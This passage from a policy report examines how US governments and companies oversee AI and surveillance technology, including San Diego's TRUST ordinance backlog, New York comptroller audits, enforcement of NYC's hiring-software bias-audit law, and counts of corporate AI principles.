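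Waivers are more worrying when the power to grant them is broad. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the officer can grant waivers without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and that waivers have no expiry date.

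Some flexibility is reasonable in a department that handles emergencies, and any waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the Office of Management and Budget's safeguards still apply. The bans that the department wrote for itself, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, are easier to waive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that an able officer could justify almost any waiver. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) also argue, in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

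### Assessments in New York, Connecticut, Maryland and Canada

New York State's central technology office dropped its rule on joint assessments in June 2026, and agencies have since done the assessments largely on their own. The office did not respond when Zou asked about the update, so its reasons are unknown.

The change fits what the office's director told legislators in February, that agencies are responsible for the risks they take. It may also reflect a shortage of central staff, or a view that the Labor Department knows its own programmes best. It will probably mean losing a second reader with technical knowledge. State auditors found in April 2025 that training for agencies was "non-existent". The office says it has since provided some, but an agency without specialists will now depend more heavily on what the vendor tells it. Large agencies with their own experts may notice little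 difference. As with the state's inventory, it is unclear whether the duty was funded.

Connecticut and Maryland also have laws that require assessments of AI used by state agencies, but Connecticut's brief inventory entries don't show which systems have been assessed. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further than the US federal memo by requiring departments to publish their assessment results. Measuring compliance would still require comparing the published results with a complete list of the systems that needed an assessment, and in all three places that list depends on departments having declared those systems.

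## Review boards that must approve each technology

Federal agencies can keep their impact assessments private, but several US cities have a stricter rule for surveillance technology, which includes AI-powered licence plate readers as well as simple trail cameras. A department must publish its assessment, present it to a review board and win a city council vote. Each technology goes through separately, so a city with hundreds of them can build up a queue that lasts for years, as San Diego did.

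### How a technology gets through San Diego's review

San Diego's council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022, after a controversy over cameras that the city had placed in streetlights without telling the public. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* and the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) describe the steps:

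1. The department decides whether a tool meets the law's definition of surveillance technology.
2. It writes a use policy and presents it to residents of every council district where it will use the tool.
3. It writes an impact report, which covers how the tool works, what it costs, whom it might harm and what the alternatives are.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, has 90 days to recommend the tool, ask for changes, object or offer no recommendation.
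5. A council committee and then the full council vote. The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the tool will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
6. Each year afterwards the department reports on how it used the tool, and the council decides whether to renew its approval.

The volunteer board only advises, and if it does nothing for 90 days, the department can go straight to the council. Any longer delay to a tool must therefore come from departments that have not written their reports or from the council's calendar.

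Departments could keep using tools the city already owned during a grace period, originally one year, while they waited for approval. Staff had to send the board at least one policy and report a month. Departments therefore lost almost nothing by delaying on these tools, but they could not start using a new one until the council had approved it.

By mid-July 2023, none of San Diego's existing tools had completed the review process. But two weeks later, the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, a network the city had turned off nearly three years before, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The police had their paperwork ready, probably because they needed the vote to turn the cameras back on.

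### One post for 400 technologies

The council had a cost estimate before it passed the law. *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), from the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, found that the city's budget included one post for the new duties, a programme manager in the Compliance Department, at $162,000. By then, departments had drawn up a rough list of about 400 technologies that the law might cover.

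Most departments had named fewer than ten, and the analysts believed that most if not all of these departments could absorb the work. They expected trouble only at the police department, which had named more than half of the 400, and the City Attorney's Office, which had named 50 to 60. Those two might ask for one or two extra posts, at $100,000 to $150,000 each, to coordinate their reports. The city had paid for someone to run the process but not for the people who would write the documents.

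One programme manager working 220 eight-hour days a year could give each of the 400 technologies about four and a half hours during the grace period. That might be enough to send instructions and chase replies, but it would not cover much drafting. StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego* reported that a review could take an agency hundreds of hours.

The analysts acknowledged that nobody had vetted the list, which included ordinary products such as Zoom and internet search engines. They also acknowledged that they could not estimate the cost of the outside consultants departments might need to judge whether a tool harmed some groups more than others. Their report suggested three ways to reduce the work: a single citywide meeting for each tool, one annual report covering several tools, and no annual report for tools that posed no threat to civil rights.

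These suggestions came late. The council had already amended the ordinance in 2020, and the 2022 vote was its second reading. The analysts warned that any change might force the city to reintroduce the ordinance and bargain with its unions again. A year later, the mayor's office was still counting one meeting per council district for every tool.

### How long the queue would take

By July 2023 the count was more than 300 technologies. Chloe Madison, an adviser to Mayor Todd Gloria, told the council that 300 technologies in nine districts meant about 2,700 community meetings, or 12 every working day for a year. Her estimate overstated the burden, because the law required meetings only in districts where a department used the tool. Even at an average of three meetings per tool, though, staff would have had to hold four every working day. One resident told the council that a meeting on police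 body cameras drew five members of the public and two officers.

The council voted unanimously to move the deadline from September 2023 to September 2026. Ike Anyanetu, who then chaired the board, said the city could meet the new date by reviewing seven or eight technologies a month.

| Pace | Reviews a month | Time to review 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinance's minimum | 1 | 25 years |
| Police technologies approved, July 2023 to December 2025 | Just under 2 | About 13 years |
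| Needed to meet the 2026 deadline | 8 | 3 years and 2 months |
| Needed to meet the original deadline | 25 | 1 year |

The ordinance's minimum reporting rate was too slow to meet its deadline. Staff who sent the board the required one report a month would have finished 12 in the grace period. Even if the minimum applied to each department separately, the police would have needed about 17 years to cover the 200 or more tools on their first list.

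The actual pace is based on *The People's Business* (2025), a San Diego City Council newsletter that lists 54 police technologies with approved policies in December 2025. The city as a whole did slightly better than the table shows because the fire department also completed some reviews, but it was still reviewing technologies at perhaps a quarter of the speed it needed.

San Diego's backlog and its progress would also both have looked smaller if the city had counted drones as one technology from the start. The document list on the *Meetings* page of the city's Privacy Advisory Board includes separate use policies for 16 models of drone, two of them versions of the same DJI Phantom, but apparently a single impact report for the police drones. Sixteen policies that differ mainly in the product name take much less work than 16 unrelated ones.

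Approval also creates more work, because every approved tool needs a yearly report. If the city had cleared all 300, the board would have had to review 25 of these reports a month indefinitely, more than ten times the rate at which the council had approved new policies. In practice the board reviews many tools together. The police presented their annual report in February 2026, and the board postponed it in early April. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) record that the board then split the 54 technologies into one report on plate readers and another on the remaining 53. A two-hour meeting would leave just over two minutes for each of the 53, although members also work in committees between meetings.

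Bundling the technologies means the board reviews most of them much less thoroughly than the ordinance describes. It is still a sensible way to handle a long list, and the plate readers deserved the extra attention.

### A narrower law

San Diego shortened the queue mainly by exempting some technologies from review. When the council extended the deadline in July 2023, it also exempted city databases and software for internal administration, such as software for tracking and managing job applicants, according to Government Technology, a trade publication. California's inventory law treats software that helps decide who gets a job as high-risk. The exemption may have covered some of these tools, depending on whether the software ranked applicants or only stored their details.

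In January 2024 the council went further and exempted police databases and security cameras, as KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reported. Other amendments changed the rules on community meetings, annual reviews and lawsuits against the city. A proposal to cut the board's review time from 90 days to 60 failed.

Gloria argued that the law covered too much and should be narrowed. He said he supported its aims but that it could not be allowed to "grind our city operations to a halt", according to KPBS (2024). The law's wording gives his argument some support. San Diego modelled its ordinance largely on Oakland's but defined surveillance technology more broadly, including the recordings, analyses and reports a tool produced. The city attorney's office wrote in 2020 that it could find no other city whose definition did this.

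Seattle's ordinance also excludes information that a person knowingly and voluntarily agrees to provide. The San Diego board's guide lists a web portal that collects names, addresses and payment details as an example of data gathering that a department should report. In Seattle, a resident who fills in the portal's form has probably consented, so the portal would not count as surveillance.

Madison told the council that San Francisco and Oakland had much less technology to review. She gave no figures, and a shorter list could reflect a narrower definition or a smaller city. How much staff time those cities paid for is also unclear. The comparison therefore supports the view that San Diego's scope was unusual, but it doesn't show that a narrower law gets reviews done on time.

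Opponents replied that the exemptions removed real oversight as well as reviews of trivial technologies. EFF, a digital rights group whose local allies had campaigned for the ordinance, called the 2024 vote a "stunning reversal". The city could have exempted Zoom and search engines without also exempting police databases, which can reveal a great deal about a person. In 2022, the budget analysts had suggested a more precise approach, in which the board or the council would exempt particular technologies from annual reports after judging them harmless. That would have kept a public decision about each technology.

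The opponents have the stronger argument on police databases, but the mayor does on office software. Neither argument depends on the budget. Reviewing a search engine would have wasted the Compliance Department's time even if it had been fully staffed, and the reasons to review police databases would be the same if the city had no money.

The exemptions probably cleared more of the backlog than the reviews did. The 54 police technologies and the 24 still awaiting review in July 2026 total 78. Even if the fire department and others account for another 20, about two-thirds of the original 300 left the queue without a council vote. Some of those were duplicates or retired equipment, and it is unclear how many were exempt.

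San Francisco also loosened its process in 2024 by moving the drafting of surveillance policies to individual departments. This relieves central staff but adds to the departments' existing work. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported in July that the city's supervisors were about to consider a large bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

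### Empty seats and late guidance

San Diego's board lost members while its review queue was at its longest. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2024) show that three resignations had cut it from eight members to five by the spring of 2024. The board did not meet in April. In May, all five members attended and unanimously recommended a batch of police tools. Another member resigned in March 2026, but by that July the board had seven members, all of whom attended.

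Vacancies can't explain much of the delay. The 90-day limit let departments go to the council whether or not the board had enough members, and no reviews were complete in July 2023, before the resignations. Erin Tsurumoto Grassi of Alliance San Diego, a community group, supported the extension but told the council that the city had failed to make existing technology a priority during the grace period. Her explanation fits the streetlight cameras, which the city reviewed on time.

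More staff might still have helped. One of the board's 2023 documents supports a new post for a city data privacy analyst. In 2026 its staff liaison was Kohta Zaiser, who also advises the mayor on council affairs and public safety.

Guidance came late as well. In 2022 the Compliance Department was planning document templates to save departments time. The volunteers set up a committee in February 2026 to write a compliance manual, and the first version came out in March with three templates. It explains what each question in the reports means and includes a sample table of risks, controls and audit steps. Departments may have had earlier templates, but a plain explanation of the law would have helped them more three years before the deadline than six months before it.

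### The deadline of 9 September 2026

A resident named Seth warned the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board in February that the city had many technologies left to review and that the public might not accept a second extension, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). In April, Zaiser expected the board to finish reviewing and approving 24 or more technologies by September. By July, he expected it only to start by September. The board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) for July record that departments were still working on the documents.

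The board had no regular meeting left before the deadline. *Privacy Advisory Board* (Blood, 2026), a notice from the board's new chair, Tim Blood, cancelled the August meeting and gave the next date as 10 September, one day after the deadline. If the first reports had arrived at that meeting and the board had used its full 90 days, they would have reached the council no earlier than 9 December. At the city's earlier pace with police tools, 24 reviews would take about a year.

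The 24 technologies therefore almost certainly missed the deadline, after which departments were supposed to go through the full review before using a surveillance tool. Neither the July minutes nor the August notice mentions another extension or a plan to switch the tools off. It is unclear what the departments did on 9 September.

The police, one of the two departments that the budget analysts thought might need extra staff, had policies for all 54 of their technologies. The July list of unfinished work covers the library, the city clerk, parks, transportation, homelessness services, several similar departments and the City Attorney's Office. Except for the City Attorney's Office, these departments had about two technologies each and were presumably among those the analysts expected to absorb the work.

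A small workload can be harder to absorb than a large one, because an officer who writes 16 drone policies gets quicker with practice, while a library manager who writes one impact report must learn the whole process for it. The order also has a more innocent explanation, since the ordinance told the board to rank existing technologies by potential impact, and plate readers plainly rank above call-recording software.

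### What a board never sees

Departments and the city attorney decide whether a tool counts as surveillance technology, so the board depends on them for its list of technologies to review. This is self-reporting again, though the board meets in public and can ask questions. In 2026 the board learned from a news report that the police had signed a contract for Flock Nova. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) described the board as kept in the dark. Blood said he would ask the mayor and the city attorney for a formal role in deciding what the law covers, and in July the board asked the city attorney to explain in public how the office makes that decision.

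New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. The council instead passed a weaker measure, Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force of officials and outside experts to recommend how the city should oversee such systems. The law did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with law enforcement.

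In April 2019 two of the task force's members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the council that the city had not given them the information they needed about its systems. The final report, published that November, made general recommendations and did not list the systems in use. City officials chaired the task force, so a lack of access explains this result better than a lack of staff. It is unclear whether the task force had its own budget.

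### When a review changed a decision

San Diego's board did eventually influence a large contract, but only after the council had overruled it. In November 2025 the board recommended that the police stop using Flock Safety's plate readers unless the department adopted dozens of new rules on data collection and oversight. 10News reported that a council committee voted unanimously a week later to disregard the recommendation.

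The full council renewed all 54 police technologies on 9 December 2025, approving the plate readers 5 to 3. Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) describes hours of public comment and more than two hours of questions from council members, much of it about Flock. The other technologies can't have had much scrutiny that evening.

Even so, the review had some effect. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reported that the police had agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations. The police chief, Scott Wahl, said his department had expanded its audits, improved its public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing data. These are changes to a system in use, as the fourth test requires, although the evidence for them is the department's own account.

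The police also told the council that they were understaffed and that plate readers made up for some of the shortage. An understaffed department has more reason to want such tools and fewer people to write the reports that justify them. The plate readers cost about $2 million a year, roughly 12 times what the city had budgeted in 2022 for the one post dedicated to overseeing all its surveillance technology.

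The next annual review had the opposite result. In October 2026, a council committee voted to end the use of the Flock readers, though the mayor could veto the move (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*). On 16 November the full council voted 7 to 0 to suspend the readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to reject the policy for the streetlight cameras, because the two systems share a contract worth nearly $12 million that the city can't split, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*.

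The board's advice was one influence among several. Residents and privacy groups had campaigned against Flock for more than a year, and many feared that federal immigration officers would get the data. But the ordinance gave them a date each year when the council had to vote on the cameras again, and without it the contract would probably have continued without a vote. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported that the cameras were still on the streetlights the day after the vote.

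## Audits and enforcement in New York

An outside auditor chooses what to examine, whereas San Diego's privacy board could review only the tools that departments and the city attorney brought to it. The auditor can read an agency's records, interview its staff, compare their answers with what other offices know, and test whether a procedure works. An audit is one of the few ways to learn whether an agency's report of "none" is true.

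New York is the best place to see what such audits achieve. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, is an elected official whose staff audit state and city agencies. Since 2023 the office has published four reports on AI:

| Published | Subject | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | How New York City agencies govern AI | January 2019 to November 2022 |
| April 2025 | How New York State agencies govern AI | January 2019 to November 2024 |
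| December 2025 | How the city enforces its law on hiring software | July 2023 to June 2025 |
| August 2026 | What the city did about the 2023 report | Position in April 2026 |

The comptroller can recommend changes but can't order them, so the 2026 report is the most useful of the four for judging whether recommendations alone lead an agency to change.

### New York City, 2023 to 2026

For the first audit, DiNapoli's staff sampled agencies including the police and the child welfare, schools and buildings departments. They found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies had to report some uses of AI every year, but the city gave them no rules on how to use it.

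The buildings department's facade inspections show how limited the annual reports were. Inspectors check the facades of buildings over six stories every five years, and the department let them use AI to spot defects in addition to the required hands-on inspection. It did not ask them to report whether they had used it, according to The Forum. Even an honest annual report from the department therefore couldn't have included how often inspectors used AI.

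A mayoral order had also moved responsibility for AI to the new Office of Technology and Innovation in January 2022, ten months before the audit period ended, so many of the gaps were older than the office.

The auditors recommended that the office adopt a single framework for AI, identify gaps in the city's policies, and put policies in place to create an effective governance structure. When they checked again, they rated all three recommendations "partially implemented", as Smart Cities Dive reported. The rating covers a wide range of progress:

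| Subject | What the city had done by April 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Developed definitions of AI | Agreement on what counts as AI |
| Rules for use | Published preliminary guidance on generative AI | A definition of acceptable use |
| Oversight | Convened a citywide steering committee | Requirements for approving tools |
| Risk | Started a risk-assessment process | A finished process; some assessments were voluntary |
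| Inventory | Published a yearly list of tools that agencies reported | A complete inventory |
| Accuracy and bias | Nothing reported | Procedures for checking data quality and monitoring results |
| Public concerns | Nothing reported | A formal process for handling them |

The city mostly produced documents and held meetings, while most of the work it left unfinished would bind agencies or require someone to test a system. Agencies still decided for themselves which tools to report, as agencies do in California and New York State.

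The city replied that its latest annual list, which the city's Local Law 35 requires, had a record number of tools. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) reported that a record number of agencies had contributed to it. This is an improvement, but even perfect reporting would not produce a full inventory of the city's AI, because the list covers only tools that use machine learning or a similar method, help to make decisions about policy or carry it out, and materially affect the public. A chatbot that employees use to summarise documents would probably not qualify.

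The reporting under Local Law 35 had at least some staff. In October 2024, Alex Foard testified that a bill to create a new oversight office could undo the "staffing processes" already set up for the law, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024).

The council unanimously passed that bill anyway in November 2025, as part of a package called the GUARD Act. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms. According to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025), the new office will audit and regulate agencies' AI tools, investigate public complaints, and publish a list of the systems it has assessed before use. The package also mandates citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation. As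 written, these laws fill several of the gaps that the auditors found.

The city was supposed to set up the office by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that the budget included six posts for it, so the duty is at least partly funded, but City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work. Six people may not be enough. California's technology department asked for five full-time staff and several contractors just to run an inventory, and New York's six would also have to test systems and handle complaints.

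### Four state agencies

The April 2025 audit covered the state's AI policy and its use in four agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. Their systems monitored prisoners' phone calls, looked for fraudulent licence applications and assisted older people.

The auditors mainly criticized the state's guidance. The state's policy was eight pages long and referred agencies to federal policies for further detail, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Only two sentences dealt with managing bias. DiNapoli objected that the policy left each agency to decide what responsible use meant, Bay News 9 reported.

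None of the four agencies had trained its staff on the risks of AI or periodically checked its systems for accuracy and fairness, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). Only the motor vehicles department had a policy requiring such checks, and it had no procedures for carrying them out. The corrections department's contract for monitoring prisoners' calls did not address bias, although a false match could lead officers to investigate a prisoner. More than a year after issuing its AI policy, the state's technology office still had no AI inventory.

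The audit also helps explain why the inventory that the state published in December 2025 omits the motor vehicles department's facial recognition system. The department had exempted the system from the AI policy, although the technology office had determined that the policy applied. The omission is therefore less likely to have been an oversight, though the department may still have asked for secrecy.

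The technology office responded quickly, appointing the state's first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, in March 2025. It also updated its policy that month in response to the auditors' findings, according to News From The States. The update came before the auditors published their report, presumably because the office had already seen a draft. The office said Amin was working on a stronger governance framework and more training. It is unclear whether the office received extra money for any of this.

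Some of the progress did not last. The auditors had urged the technology office to support agencies actively, but in June 2026 the office stopped requiring some agencies to assess risks jointly with its staff. State Comptroller DiNapoli had said in 2025 that he would propose a law requiring regular independent audits of the state's AI. Audits on a fixed schedule would reveal sooner whether an agency had reversed a change made under scrutiny; the comptroller took about three years to check on the city.

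### A law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires private employers to arrange audits of software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or candidates for promotion. The text of the law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, bars an employer from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of its use.

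The main calculation in a bias audit compares the selection rates of different groups. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to a company, and its software advances 200 of the men (50 percent) and 108 of the women (36 percent). The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.72. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

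*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department doesn't approve auditors or set standards for the test data they may use when a tool has too little historical data.

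The agency's rules also make the law fairly easy for employers to avoid. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same résumé-scoring software, but one gives the score the most weight and the other weighs it equally with a manager's rating, only the first needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how either company weighs the score.

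Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so one continuing violation could cost an employer about $547,500 a year. But enforcement relies mainly on complaints, and the agency asks people who complain to name the tool and explain what the employer did wrong. An applicant would normally learn about the software from the employer's notice, so employers who ignore the law entirely, including the notice requirement, are the hardest to report.

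### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches took place in autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

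These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software fell outside the rules, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and the sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates for professional jobs.

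There is some evidence that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise withholding an audit, since a published ratio of 0.7 might help an applicant sue, while the fine for publishing nothing was unlikely and smaller than what a lawsuit could cost.

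The law changed the decision of at least one company, which told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City.

### What the auditors found about enforcement

DiNapoli's staff examined the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. They interviewed officials at the consumer agency, the Office of Technology and Innovation and the city's human rights commission, and placed test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

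Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the consumer agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The agency received very few complaints but had not looked into why. Misrouted calls are an obvious possible reason.

The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data, and how the company posted its results. These remain potential violations because the agency declined to investigate them all fully. Some may turn out to be harmless, but the total would probably still be well above one.

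The choice of companies is a bigger weakness than the count. The agency took the 32 from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. It was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and its review couldn't catch an employer that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller's auditors concluded that the agency could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The law's text supports the auditors, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint. But it gives the agency no specific tools for finding employers that stay silent.

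### Money and staff

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration had provided no new resources when the law passed in his final month in office. De Blasio left office 18 months before enforcement began, so the next administration, which Mayuga served, had time to ask for money. She did not say whether it had done so.

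In its response to the auditors, the agency again cited limited resources, this time to explain why it relied on complaints. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance because the agency had reviewed 32 companies, all of which had published audits.

Lack of money explains only part of the failure. Finding employers that use hiring software without disclosing it would take investigators with time and technical knowledge, which the agency probably lacked. But the agency also didn't use its own formal workbook for checking bias audits, and it didn't consult the Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations, although it had done so when writing the rules. Even at two days each, careful reviews of 32 companies would have taken 64 working days, or about 0.3 of a full-time position for one year. Existing staff could probably have done that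 work over two years if a manager had made it a priority.

The auditors' reported recommendations for both the state and the city covered policies, guidance, training, complaint handling and procedures. None included a budget or a staff position. This is reasonable, since part of an auditor's job is to check whether an agency used what it already had. It also let agencies accept the advice without working out who would carry it out.

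The consumer agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify its complaint instructions, train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations on its own. These steps were the most likely to bring in more cases, and so more work.

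The agency's resources have since grown, for reasons that seem to have little to do with the audit. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner in early 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, reports that Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capacity, including a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. The new staff also have to deal with personalised pricing, junk fees and subscription traps, so the expansion doesn't show that the agency enforces Local Law 144 any better. As of August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page invited complaints about employers that had skipped the bias audit, and still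 carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

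## Company AI commitments

Nobody outside a company can check how it carries out its own AI principles the way New York's comptroller could check the consumer agency's work, by reading its files and repeating its checks on 32 employers. A company adopts its principles without a public vote, so no analyst writes a fiscal note, and it pays for the work from a private budget. It can also drop them quietly. Apart from a few legal duties, such as the audits that New York City requires for hiring software, outsiders learn only what the company publishes or what its employees reveal.

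For most company commitments, it is therefore unclear whether the work was funded, partly funded or unfunded. OpenAI is a rare exception because it announced a specific amount of resources in advance, and people close to the work later described how much of that amount it provided.

### From principles to work

AI principles are usually a short list of aims, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. They affect a product only if someone is responsible for applying them, reviews the product before launch and can stop it.

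Suppose a bank's product team wants to launch a loan pre-screening tool in six weeks. The responsible AI team asks for error rates by age group, which take the product team two weeks to produce. The rates show that the tool wrongly rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, and fixing this would take another two months. If the head of lending can launch anyway, the review is only advisory. If the responsible AI team can block the launch, the bank has to pay for the delay as well as the reviewers' salaries, and the delay may well cost more.

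The business software company SAP has published one of the fuller descriptions of such a process. According to *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025), a progress report by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on their social and environmental conduct, SAP's ethics policy covers every AI system it develops or uses, including models from partners. The executive board is accountable for the results. Every AI project needs an ethics assessment, and SAP can turn a project down as a result. The company has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. If each review took one working day, the reviews would take one person almost seven years. The total doesn't show how many projects SAP declined or changed, which an outsider would need to know for the fourth test.

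Google and Microsoft have described similar arrangements. Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, a summary of a conference session, reports that Google sets requirements for each model and safeguards for each application, followed by executive review and monitoring after launch. Microsoft described an Office of Responsible AI, a programme for sensitive uses and oversight by its board. These are the companies' own accounts, and a description of a review process can't show how often reviews stopped anything.

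### Counting principles at 200 technology companies

The World Benchmarking Alliance assesses 200 of the most influential technology companies, including chip makers, phone networks and social media platforms. Under its rule, set out on the data-sharing site Wikirate, a company's AI principles count only if the company wrote them itself, applies them to the whole group and publishes them on a web page or in a policy document. Signing up to an international framework doesn't count, and neither does a passage in an annual report. The rule doesn't require evidence that anyone carries out the principles.

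| Date | Companies assessed | Companies with AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 14 |
| Early 2023 | 200 | 44 |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 |
| 2025 | 200 | 77 |

Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. The total rose by only six, so three companies must have dropped out of the count, perhaps because they withdrew their principles, left the sample or stopped meeting the criteria.

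Investor pressure probably caused some of the earlier growth. In 2022 the alliance convened a coalition of investors to press 44 technology companies to publish principles, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Some companies privately told the coalition that its pressure had started or sped up their decision. But ChatGPT came out two months after the campaign began, and companies had other reasons to say something about AI. The alliance describes the relationship as a correlation.

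Far fewer companies go beyond principles. In 2025, 41 of the 200 included respect for human rights in their principles, 38 committed to a regional or international AI framework, and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had done a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's AI could affect rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

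The zero means that no company published enough to prove a thorough assessment. It can't be compared with the 16 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance counted as having conducted such assessments in its 2024 data, up from six the year before, because the alliance has since tightened its criteria. Those companies almost certainly did not all stop. The alliance says that only Microsoft's commissioned study of technology licensed to law enforcement comes close to meeting the new criteria. Companies that claimed to do assessments rarely disclosed which systems they covered, who might be affected or what they found. *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026), also from the alliance, repeated the finding of zero.

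The number of companies with a governance structure such as an AI ethics committee rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. Companies can easily announce a committee that meets only once a year, and the alliance acknowledged that it could not yet tell effective structures from those that "exist only on paper".

Principles can also leave out awkward subjects. Only 26 of the 200 companies mention jobs or the workforce in connection with AI, and just one explicitly says that AI may displace jobs, according to a brief by the World Benchmarking Alliance (2026).

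A company without published AI principles may still be careful, however. Nintendo has no standalone AI policy, so it is not in the count of 77, but it says it avoids using new generative AI tools in designing its games, partly because of the legal risks to privacy and intellectual property. Many published principles cannot be shown to have led to a product decision like this.

Investors can ask companies questions that the public can't, but they don't always get answers. Of the 76 companies that the coalition had approached by November 2025, 52 responded in some way and 31 agreed to a meeting. Among the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging. At other companies, investors usually dealt with investor relations staff, who sometimes brought in the people doing the work and sometimes blocked access to them. Several companies that ignored the investors answered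 the alliance's researchers, and some did the reverse, so a company's silence toward one group is weak evidence about the company.

### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

Technology companies have more reason than most to publish AI policies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers a wider sample of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, drawn from their AI Company Data Initiative.

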